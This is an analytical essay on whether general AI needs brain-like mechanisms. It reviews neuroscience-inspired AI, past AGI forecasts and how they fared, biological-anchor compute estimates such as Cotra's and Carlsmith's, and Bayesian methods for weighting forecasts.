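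The hand's physical details may matter most for dexterity. In 1990 Tad McGeer built a pair of legs whose shape and weight let them walk down a gentle slope without a motor or controller. Soft fingertips similarly make a grip more forgiving. Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from video, because video leaves out touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. If he is right, robots need better skin and records of what it senses, and both can be developed without understanding the cerebellum.

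## What AI has achieved without copying the brain, and how earlier forecasts fared

There is now some evidence about whether engineers must understand a part of the brain before they can replace it. Over the past two decades, some AI researchers borrowed from neuroscience and others ignored it. Several people also published forecasts based on the brain, and some of the dates they predicted have passed.

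### DeepMind's bet on the brain's algorithms

Demis Hassabis designed video games before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In The Kurzweil Library's interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to use the procedures the brain uses to solve problems (Marr's middle level), but expected to implement them quite differently in silicon. He had no interest in copying neurons, and thought that approach would take at least 50 years to produce AGI. Two days later he was due to give a talk listed in *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning". He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman the same year.

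Hassabis complained that no learning algorithm could get from perception to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He planned to use brain scans and single-cell recordings to find out how the brain does this, and then to program the same method. Language models can now explain what a city is and estimate the weight of a piano. Their developers achieved this by training the models on text, without first discovering how the brain forms either concept.

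Hassabis and three colleagues reviewed AI research that draws on the brain in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement, and saw two uses for neuroscience. Engineers can draw new algorithms from it, as they did with replay in the Atari program. They can also use it to assess an algorithm they already have, because a method that the brain also uses is probably worth pursuing.

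Legg had relied on the second use in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a blog post he wrote while working among neuroscientists in London. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He answered that the brain uses it, and that each hint from the brain narrows the range of designs engineers have to search. He was right about reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train nearly all the leading language models.

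AI researchers were borrowing from neuroscience before DeepMind existed. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in the 2010s, descend from a design that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980 and modelled on findings about the visual cortex of cats. But Fukushima and DeepMind's researchers borrowed functions and algorithms, and they didn't need to simulate receptors or proteins to make these methods work.

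### The bitter lesson

In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back on seventy years of AI research. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, until a simpler method with more computing power overtakes it. In chess, programs that searched more moves overtook programs that relied heavily on human strategy. Sutton thought the same had happened in Go, speech recognition and vision. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

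Marblestone recalls in *Asterisk* that many AI researchers had accepted this by about 2020, and applied it to details borrowed from the brain as well as to other hand-built ones. Language models were the main reason. He writes that the transformer "owes little to the brain". Its central operation, attention, lets the network weigh every earlier word when it processes a new one. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced an early version for machine translation in 2014, has said that he was partly thinking of English exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between two texts.

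Researchers at OpenAI put numbers on the benefit of scale in 2020. They found that a language model's loss L fell with the computing power C used to train it, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The improvement was expensive but predictable, and it required no new knowledge of the cortex.

Sutton's lesson is compatible with borrowing ideas from the brain, though it is sometimes taken to mean that the brain has nothing to offer. He helped to develop temporal-difference learning, which came partly from theories of animal behaviour and is the kind of short, general rule he recommends. He also agreed with the mechanism camp that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated. Allen and Greaves inferred from such complexity that progress would be slow, whereas Sutton concluded that people should build learners that can acquire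 those contents instead of trying to write them down. Marblestone expects a "sweet lesson" to follow in the 2030s, when developers might learn from neuroscience which training signals to use.

### Forecasts that relied on the brain

Forecasters have reasoned from the brain in different ways. The neuroscientist Henry Markram planned to rebuild it from its cells. Legg combined growth in computing power with what neuroscientists knew about learning. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in a 2015 blog post how much computing a brain does. Steve Potter, the neuroengineer AI Impacts interviewed that year, relied on his general sense of how complicated the brain is.

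| Forecast | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Markram, July 2009: a simulated human brain within ten years | Failed |
| Legg, December 2011: a simple system that learns to see, hear, move and use language, by the end of 2019 | Missed; the nearest match came in 2022 |
| Legg, December 2009: roughly human-level AGI, most likely in 2025, with a 90% chance that it falls between 2018 and 2036 | Open, though the likeliest year has passed |
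| Hassabis, August 2010: AGI by brain emulation at least 50 years away | Open until 2060 |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011: no human-level AI by 2045 | Open |
| Dettmers, 2015: a supercomputer matches the brain in 2037 at the earliest, more likely after 2080 | Open |
| Potter, 2015: over a hundred years until a robot butler can convince you it is human | Open, and too vague to score cleanly |

The two forecasts that had failed by 2026 were both optimistic, but that is weak evidence against optimists in general, because forecasts that something will happen soon can be tested sooner. A forecast that it will take a century can't fail for decades unless the thing arrives. Until then, the pessimists can be judged only on the reasons they gave.

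### Markram's ten years

According to The Atlantic's *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), Markram told an audience in Oxford that a human brain could be simulated, saying "We can do it within 10 years." The European Union then planned to spend about a billion euros on his Human Brain Project. Two years after the project started, Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* described it as in disarray. The project changed leaders, turned to brain atlases and computing tools, and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

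Around 2020, Markram told Mackenzie in *The Markram Interviews Part Three* that his public promises were "vision statements", distinct from the milestones in his grants. He had expected neuroscientists to pool their data and agree on how to label it, but most hadn't. His separate Blue Brain Project had found rules for wiring a model of the mouse's neocortex, with 11 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, but tracing data was so sparse that the team had to predict where the synapses went. He hoped for a first draft of a whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028. Modelling a human brain would need a computer a thousand times more powerful than his, and wasn't yet on the project's roadmap.

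This supports the mechanism camp's claim that copying a brain in detail is slow. It doesn't show that general AI has to wait for a copy, and a copy delivered on time might not have helped. Dettmers complained in 2015 that detailed brain simulations reproduce realistic patterns of activity without storing a memory or recognising an apple. He would have taken them more seriously as a sign of progress in AI if a simulated visual system had done well on a standard image-recognition test.

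### What Legg got right

Legg's post is more useful to check because he gave his reasons separately. He expected the fastest supercomputer to perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The record that year was a little under half that, and Frontier passed the mark in 2022. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning. He saw the cortex as the hard part and doubted that neuroscientists would help AI much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would fill the cortex's role within ten years.

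That guess holds up fairly well. Legg correctly judged which field would supply the missing part, though he didn't know what that part would be. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the part of today's AI that Karpathy likens to cortex. The methods Legg listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, have mostly fallen out of use.

His forecast of a simple general system was about two and a half years too early. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, although it couldn't process sound.

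Carl Shulman raised a good objection to Legg's dates for AGI itself, commenting that anyone claiming a 90% chance for so narrow a range ought to explain why other experts disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both fields and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he conceded that they were probably a biased sample. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which stretches much further into the future. The middle of his forecast has barely changed since. He now puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines this as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, so physical work doesn't count. Full AGI, which would include inventing scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

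Part of his case can't be scored. When he asked leading researchers whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years, they told him they nearly did already. Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals, and people differ on whether current knowledge counts as understanding.

### How the pessimists' reasons have fared

Allen and Greaves's forecast runs to 2045, but one of its premises already looks doubtful. According to AI Impacts' account of their argument, they thought AI research was not improving exponentially and was unlikely to. Since then, at least one broad measure of AI capability has grown exponentially for several years.

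Dettmers made the most explicit calculation of the brain's computing power. The usual method multiplies the number of synapses by how often neurons fire. With his figures of 10 trillion synapses and 200 pulses a second, this gives 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dettmers argued that this method misses the processing inside each neuron's branches, so he treated every neuron as a small convolutional network. This gave about 10²¹ operations a second, half a million times more, which he regarded as a minimum because it left out genes and proteins.

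In 2015 the fastest computer managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on a test that resembles practical work. It would have to double about 21 times to reach his total, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes:

- One doubling a year gives about 2037.
- One every 1.8 years gives 2053.
- One every 3 years gives 2078.

By mid-2025 the record on the same test had risen to 17.4 × 10¹⁵, nearly five doublings in ten years. At that rate, about one doubling every two years, the crossing would come around 2058. His range looks sensible as a forecast about supercomputers.

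The link from supercomputers to intelligence is much weaker. Dettmers attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, but the woman born without a cerebellum understood language normally. If his total is right, most of that computation can't be necessary for general intelligence. Language models are further evidence of this. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 10¹³ operations a second, a hundred-millionth of his figure for the brain. Training takes vastly more, and such a model can't do everything a person can, but its abilities are still evidence against his view that it is "rather naïve" to expect general intelligence from much less computing than a brain does.

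Dettmers still doubts that AGI is coming, but in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) he argues from chips and data rather than from his estimate of the brain. He writes that moving information around a chip takes more resources than computing with it, and that graphics processors stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. He expected scaling to continue for only one or perhaps two more years, a forecast that will be easy to check by the end of 2027. He also insists that AGI must include physical work, for which data is too expensive to collect. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts that leave out robots, but it depends on the price of data rather than on anything about the brain.

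Potter gave AI Impacts few reasons that could be checked. He thought that the brain was far more complex than Kurzweil believed and that neuroscience had so far helped AI little. He expected that to change, and suggested that engineers could improve self-driving cars by studying bees or recording drivers' brains. Waymo's engineers instead relied on sensors, maps and driving data, and its cars now carry passengers without a driver.

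Potter's butler combines conversation with physical work, which have turned out to be very different abilities. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat by text with a person and a program for five minutes, then say which was which. When told to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73% of the time. No robot is close to doing that while also carrying a tray up the stairs and passing for human at close range. Potter didn't specify how long the butler must keep up the deception, or whether it has to look human.

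### What general measures show

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which means the length has doubled at least eight times in about three years. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

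Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. In September 2026, Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. Progress on this scale has been steady since 2024, with no sign so far of the plateau Dettmers thought he saw in late 2025.

Neither measure has a threshold for general intelligence. A system that can do a two-day programming task half the time may still be unable to learn a colleague's preferences or fold a shirt. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite way of checking the result, which much office work lacks. Systems still learn poorly on the job, and robots are still unreliable in places they haven't seen. AI systems also need far more data than people do. A child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Meta's Llama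 3 models trained on.

### Was biology dispensable, or did text supply its products?

Those who think general AI can do without the brain's evolved systems can read this record as clear support for their view. Developers gave a general learner data and computing power, and the resulting systems write software and prove theorems without a hippocampus or hypothalamus. On this reading, the brain's machinery is only one way to produce intelligence.

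The other reading is that the models did depend on those brain systems, but indirectly. People with a hippocampus, drives and hands wrote the text the models learned from. They had already picked out what was worth noticing, connected causes to effects, and recorded that stoves burn and that friends resent being ignored. A network that learns to predict their writing can acquire what those faculties produced without having them itself. Sutton made a related point to Patel in September 2025, when he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. By his own lesson, relying on that knowledge might eventually hold them back.

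Some evidence for the second reading is that language models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding steps were the same. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better in 2024 but still had more trouble with unlikely answers.

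Systems that went beyond their examples are evidence for the first reading. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi using only the rules and games against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct answers, without showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71%. But AlphaZero could only play board games, and R1-Zero started from a model that had already been trained on trillions of words. So far, every system with a wide range of abilities has learned from a great deal of human writing, while systems trained without human examples have been narrow. This favours the second reading as an account of how AI became general.

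AI's reliance on human writing matters less than it might seem for office work, because the writing exists and developers can go on using it. Knowledge that people gained through their own memory and motivation is just as useful to an employer if a machine learned it from their writing. This reliance becomes a problem where people left no record, as with the forces their fingers apply or the unwritten habits of an office.

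Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew before Einstein's work on relativity, then seeing whether it arrives at the theory. That would test whether a model can go beyond its sources, but those sources would still be products of human brains. To test whether AI can succeed without learning from what human brains produced, someone would have to train a system with no text, demonstrations or human ratings, in a rich simulated world where it learned only from its own senses and actions. If an ordinary network with a simple reward learned to plan, use tools and solve unfamiliar problems there, the brain's evolved systems would look unnecessary.

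A failure would be harder to interpret, since the simulation might be too poor or the computer too small. The researchers would then need to add one brain-like part at a time, such as innate drives or a fast memory for single events, and repeat the training. If one addition turned a narrow learner into a general one, and extra computing power didn't, they would have found something that language models had been getting from people.

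## Turning the judgement into a date

Nobody has run that experiment, so forecasters have had to guess how much of the brain's machinery AI needs. Those who start from biology usually estimate how much computing power that machinery would require and when somebody could afford it. This method makes it easy to see how much more computing power extra detail would require, but it gives a sensible date only if computing power is what developers lack.

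### The price of each layer of biology

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They listed levels of detail at which someone might simulate a human brain and estimated the computing power needed for each. One level follows the voltage in every small compartment of every neuron:

10¹⁵ compartments × 1,000 operations per update × 10,000 updates a second = 10²² operations a second

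They then projected when $1 million would buy that much computing power. They assumed that power per dollar would grow tenfold every 3.7 years for the optimistic dates, as it had in supercomputers, and every 6.4 years for the cautious dates, as it had in ordinary computers.

| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
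| Individual neurons and their pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, plus neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| The same, plus proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| The same, plus the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| The same, plus where those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
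| Single molecules and their random movements | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Someone who thinks a copy must include small molecules, not just neurons and their pulses, therefore has to wait 25 to 45 years longer. Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap expected the right level to lie between these two levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that details stop mattering below some level. For example, physicists can predict a laser's output without following each atom, but they can't predict turbulence while ignoring the small eddies. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, no feasible simulation would work.

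The earliest dates have now passed, so we can compare the trends with actual prices. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost about $10,000. At that price, $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ operations a second. The optimistic trend reached that level in about 2012 and the cautious one in about 2029, so the actual date fell between them. However, the chip is fastest at low-precision arithmetic. At the price of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, $1 million bought only about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is close to the cautious trend.

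Building fast enough computers has turned out to be easier than mapping a brain. The largest supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the roadmap's estimate of what is enough to simulate individual neurons and their pulses, but nobody has a wiring map of even a mouse's brain. The projected years are best read as a record of what people expected computers to cost. They weren't dates for general AI, and they didn't allow for delays in scanning a brain.

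### Matching a brain without simulating it

An AI system has to do what a brain does, which may take far less computing than simulating a brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing would be enough. The estimate he found most persuasive starts from the usual count of signals crossing synapses. He put this at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

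Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Dettmers had treated 10²¹ as a minimum because he assumed that each neuron does far more useful work. Carlsmith is more persuasive on what AI needs, because he asked what it would take to match the brain's performance rather than reproduce its activity. He warned that the science was far from settled, and that having enough hardware didn't mean human-level AI would arrive soon, since somebody still has to create the software.

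Developers now create most of that software by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network takes about 10¹⁹ operations to train and about 10¹⁰ to classify a picture. A forecast based on the brain therefore also has to include an estimate of how much training a brain-like system would need.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took on that problem in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much training would be needed for transformative AI, which she expected to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. A program that did professional work remotely could qualify, even if it couldn't do physical tasks. She used six biological quantities as guides, or anchors, and her estimates are for the algorithms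 of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis | Median number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to the age of 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with as much computing power as a brain, but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
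| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ in all. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because machines learn less efficiently than people. She then raised the result to 10²⁸, reasoning that if training were much cheaper than this, some company would already have done it.

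For the evolution anchor, she assumed that a typical ancestor was something like a tiny worm that performed 10,000 operations a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴¹ operations. She thought engineers could probably manage with fewer. Training AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level, took about 10²³ operations, fewer than those animals together performed in a second.

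The neural-network anchors differ in their horizon, which Epoch AI describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. The calculation is

training = operations per second × seconds per piece of feedback × pieces of feedback

Cotra estimates that a brain-sized network performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and her medians imply roughly 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback. Multiplying these two figures by a horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, gives about 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

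The dispute about the brain's evolved systems affects this forecast mostly through the horizon, which is how long a model must run before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that learns from text gets feedback on every word. If that is enough, because human writing already contains much of what memory and motivation gave the people who wrote it, the horizon is short. But evolution selected animals for how well they did over a whole life, including how quickly they learned new skills. If developers have to train a machine to learn quickly by letting it try to learn things for months at a time, the horizon is long and training takes about ten million times as much computation.

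The genome anchor tests the argument that a small genome means a simple design. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design a network so compact, and she used mice, whose genomes are about as large as ours, as a check. If genome size set the cost of training, a system with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power that learned new video games as well as a person does would have cost only a couple of million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn quickly, which fits the view that a short design can still be hard to find.

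According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra gave the short, medium and long horizons weights of 15%, 30% and 20%. She gave 5% to the lifetime anchor and 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low, which leaves 20% for the genome and evolution anchors together.

### How the growth rate outweighed the biology

Cotra's forecast centred on the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that her anchors held up well and that her main mistake was underestimating how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result. She had assumed that they made training about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but the later figures Alexander uses show efficiency tripling each year. With growth in computing power included,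 effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

The table shows how this affects each anchor. It starts from the 10²³ operations that Alexander gives for GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes growth never slows. The years come from simple arithmetic and are not Cotra's or Alexander's forecasts.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
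| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but at the faster growth rate their dates are only about twelve years apart. For anyone who accepts this method and expects fast growth to continue, a large error about biology can therefore produce only a modest error in the date. The expectation of fast growth is the weak point, because spending on chips and power can't keep multiplying indefinitely. If growth slows in the next few years, the dates for the higher anchors move back by decades.

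Alexander reports that putting the measured growth into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model gives a date of 2030. That agreement with current opinion shouldn't count for much, because the event the model predicts hasn't happened yet. *Open Thread 422* quotes a reader of his blog, David Schneider-Joseph, who found a deeper problem. Cotra had estimated how far machine learning lagged behind the brain partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. They can't show where algorithms stood in 2020, so there is little reason to start counting progress from that year.

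### If the missing thing is an algorithm

Computing power is a poor guide to when general AI will arrive if nobody yet knows which algorithm to run. Byrnes made this argument in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm and will eventually find it. He said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions but wanted to see what followed from them.

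On these assumptions, he thought developers could plausibly (with a chance of more than about 25%) go from understanding the algorithm to training transformative AI on an industrial scale in under ten years, and that a training run could cost less than $10 million. He based this timescale on deep learning, which took seven years to get from its first striking success in image recognition, in 2012, to GPT-2. Engineers could reuse many of the chips, tools and skills built up since, so his middle guess was three to six years. Training itself might be quick. AlphaStar's 10²³ operations took 14 days, so ten times as many would take 140 days on the same machines if the new algorithm could be split between chips as easily.

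Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor partly because companies could already afford that much computing but hadn't produced transformative AI. Byrnes answered that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also rejected her thousandfold allowance for inefficiency, because a program that used the brain's algorithm directly should need less computing than one that simulated neurons.

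His reply is sound if the assumptions hold, and it changes what a forecaster should watch. Cotra's method has AI approaching the target along a visible curve, but on Byrnes's, cheap hardware could exist for years before anyone discovers how to use it. AI would then reach the target perhaps five years after that discovery, and the trend in computing power doesn't show when the discovery will come.

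### Cannell's single curve

Jacob Cannell, who described the cortex as a general-purpose learner, went the other way and tied intelligence closely to computing. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of a well-designed brain or network depends mainly on how much it computes while it learns:

total training = operations per second × seconds of learning

A honey bee has a billion synapses, each working up to 100 times a second, and takes a million seconds to mature, which gives 10¹⁷ operations. His figures for other animals were 10¹⁹ for a lizard, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a person. GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³, came between the raven and the person. He expected the largest AI projects to reach the human level between 2026 and 2032 and gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032. He didn't say exactly which physical tasks he was counting, but he expected robots to lag behind.

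The model is appealingly simple and needs no list of brain parts. But Cannell chose the examples and ranked many of them by his own judgement. He judged a program that plays Minecraft to be somewhere between a cat and a raven, and it is hard to say what observation would show him wrong. Computation alone also doesn't produce learning. His table includes the computers that maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations without learning anything.

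Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than Cannell's figure for a person. Larger models have followed, and they still learn poorly on the job. This doesn't refute him, since he treated the human figure as the point where success becomes possible and expected that developers might need some new algorithms. But a shortage of computing no longer explains what the models lack. His 75% now depends mostly on how fast researchers find better learning algorithms, which is hard to predict from the curve.

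### What evolution's success can tell us

Cannell also suggested that evolution found the brain's basic design long ago, and that perhaps it wasn't very hard to find. Zador similarly inferred from the recent arrival of humans that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add to a mouse. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained why such arguments are weaker than they look.

Intelligence might evolve on one in ten planets with simple life, or on only one in a trillion. If there are a vast number of such planets, it will evolve somewhere in either case, and everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. The fact that our own ancestors became intelligent is therefore only weak evidence about which rate is right. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody is around to observe the failures.

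The effect also distorts the evolution anchor. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations is the amount of computing on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If that happens on only one planet in a million, a developer who blindly repeated the process should expect to need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations. The timing of our evolution is suspect evidence for a similar reason. A planet stays habitable for a limited time, so observers will always find that every step to intelligence fitted into that time, even if some steps were extremely unlikely.

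Some philosophers think people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This rule would make the first universe more likely and restore much of the original argument. Shulman and Bostrom considered this rule and its rivals, and there is no agreement on which is right.

Evidence from other branches of the evolutionary tree is less affected by this problem, because our existence didn't require octopuses or crows to be clever. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. Flexible learning has evolved more than once since then, so it probably isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. We know of no second case of human language. A forecaster can therefore use evolution as moderate evidence that animal-like learning is within reach, but should give it little weight when judging the last step to human abilities.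 Arguments based on what AI systems already do avoid the problem entirely.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster who can't choose between these views can give each a weight. The numbers below are invented to show the method. The target is a system that can do nearly all remote office work, excluding physical tasks, by the end of 2035.

| View | Weight | Chance of general AI by 2035 if the view is right | Contribution |
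|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| New brain-like algorithms are needed | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Cellular detail is needed | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about 51%** |

A sceptic who agreed with every figure in the third column but used weights of 20%, 50% and 30% would get about 35%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from different judgements about the brain.

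Doubling the figure for cellular detail to 4% would hardly change the total. The weights matter more. Moving ten points of weight from present methods to brain-like algorithms lowers the total by 3 points, and moving them to cellular detail lowers it by about 7. Even a 10% weight on cellular detail looks generous for this target, since the earlier estimates for memory and motivation come to about 5% at most, and that assumes machines need the brain's own algorithm for memory.

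Changing the target changes the figures in the third column. If the machine also has to do physical work, a forecaster might cut the 70% figure to 40% and the 40% figure to 25%. With the original weights, the total would then be about 30%.

New evidence should change the weights. Suppose that by the end of 2027 a company shows an AI system that learns an unfamiliar office job over three months about as well as a new employee, using recognisably present methods. A forecaster might have given this a 50% chance if present methods suffice, 20% if new brain-like algorithms are needed and 5% if cellular detail is. By Bayes' rule, each weight is multiplied by the matching chance, and the results are scaled to add up to 100%:

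0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

These add up to 0.335. Dividing each by that sum gives new weights of about 75%, 24% and 1%, which raise the forecast from 51% to about 62%. The sceptic's forecast would rise from 35% to 51%, the same as the other forecaster's original forecast.

If 2027 ended without such a system, the same rule would lower the first forecast to about 46%. The fall is smaller than the rise because the forecaster thought failure more likely than success. Someone who plans to become more confident after a success, but not less confident after a failure, is using the evidence selectively. The calculation is simplified because it leaves the chances in the third column unchanged, though a system that learned a job in 2027 would probably raise those too.

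### Requirements that succeed or fail together

The most common way to get too low a number is to list everything general AI needs and multiply. Suppose it needs machine versions of three subsystems, and each has a 70% chance of being ready by 2035. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%.

If they always succeed or fail together, it is 70%.

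Successes on the three subsystems are unlikely to be independent. The same companies work on all of them, with the same chips, money and training methods, and a better way to update weights safely would help both an office assistant and a robot that keeps failing to open a drawer. The right procedure is to estimate the chance of each success given the ones before it. If continual learning has a 70% chance, success there raises the chance for lasting goals to 85%, and success at both raises the chance for the third subsystem to 90%, then the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 54%.

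A forecaster can also make the opposite error of treating the parts as perfectly linked. One part can still delay the rest, as poor dexterity has held back robots that recognise objects well.

### One discovery or twenty

The same problem arises for people who think AI needs new brain-like algorithms, because finding those algorithms could take one discovery or many. Byrnes discussed this with a commenter on a 2025 essay in which he argued that a new kind of AI could advance very suddenly. He claimed that once a brain-like system did anything impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years.

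The commenter replied that the brain might contain something like 20 separate innovations. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation should have been useful on its own when it appeared. The genome has ample room for 20, and the six layers of the cortex, with their different cells and connections, could reflect several. If so, researchers might find a few of them, build an early and limited general AI, and still have years of work ahead.

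Byrnes answered that many parts of the brain are essential, so a system that lacked them wouldn't be impressive in the first place. He thinks the cortex contains the main secret, and that the other parts either don't matter to language models or use methods AI researchers already have, such as temporal-difference learning.

Both arguments have a gap. The commenter is right that each evolutionary step had to help an animal, but a step that helps a fish may not visibly improve a program that writes reports. Byrnes's answer depends on the cortex running a single algorithm, and Marblestone said nobody knows whether it does.

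The number of discoveries has a surprisingly large effect on a date, even when the average wait is the same. If a single discovery is equally likely to come at any moment and takes 20 years on average, the chance that it comes within ten years is

1 − e^(−10/20) = 0.39, or 39%.

If researchers instead need 20 discoveries, one after another, each taking a year on average, the expected wait is still 20 years. But the chance of finishing within ten years is only about 0.3%, because short and long waits tend to cancel out. Working on several discoveries at once or using AI systems to help with the research would raise that chance. A forecaster who gives brain-like algorithms a 40% chance of producing general AI by 2035 is therefore assuming something close to Byrnes's position, that few discoveries are left. Someone who agrees with his commenter should use a much lower figure for complete general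 AI, but should also expect useful partial versions along the way.
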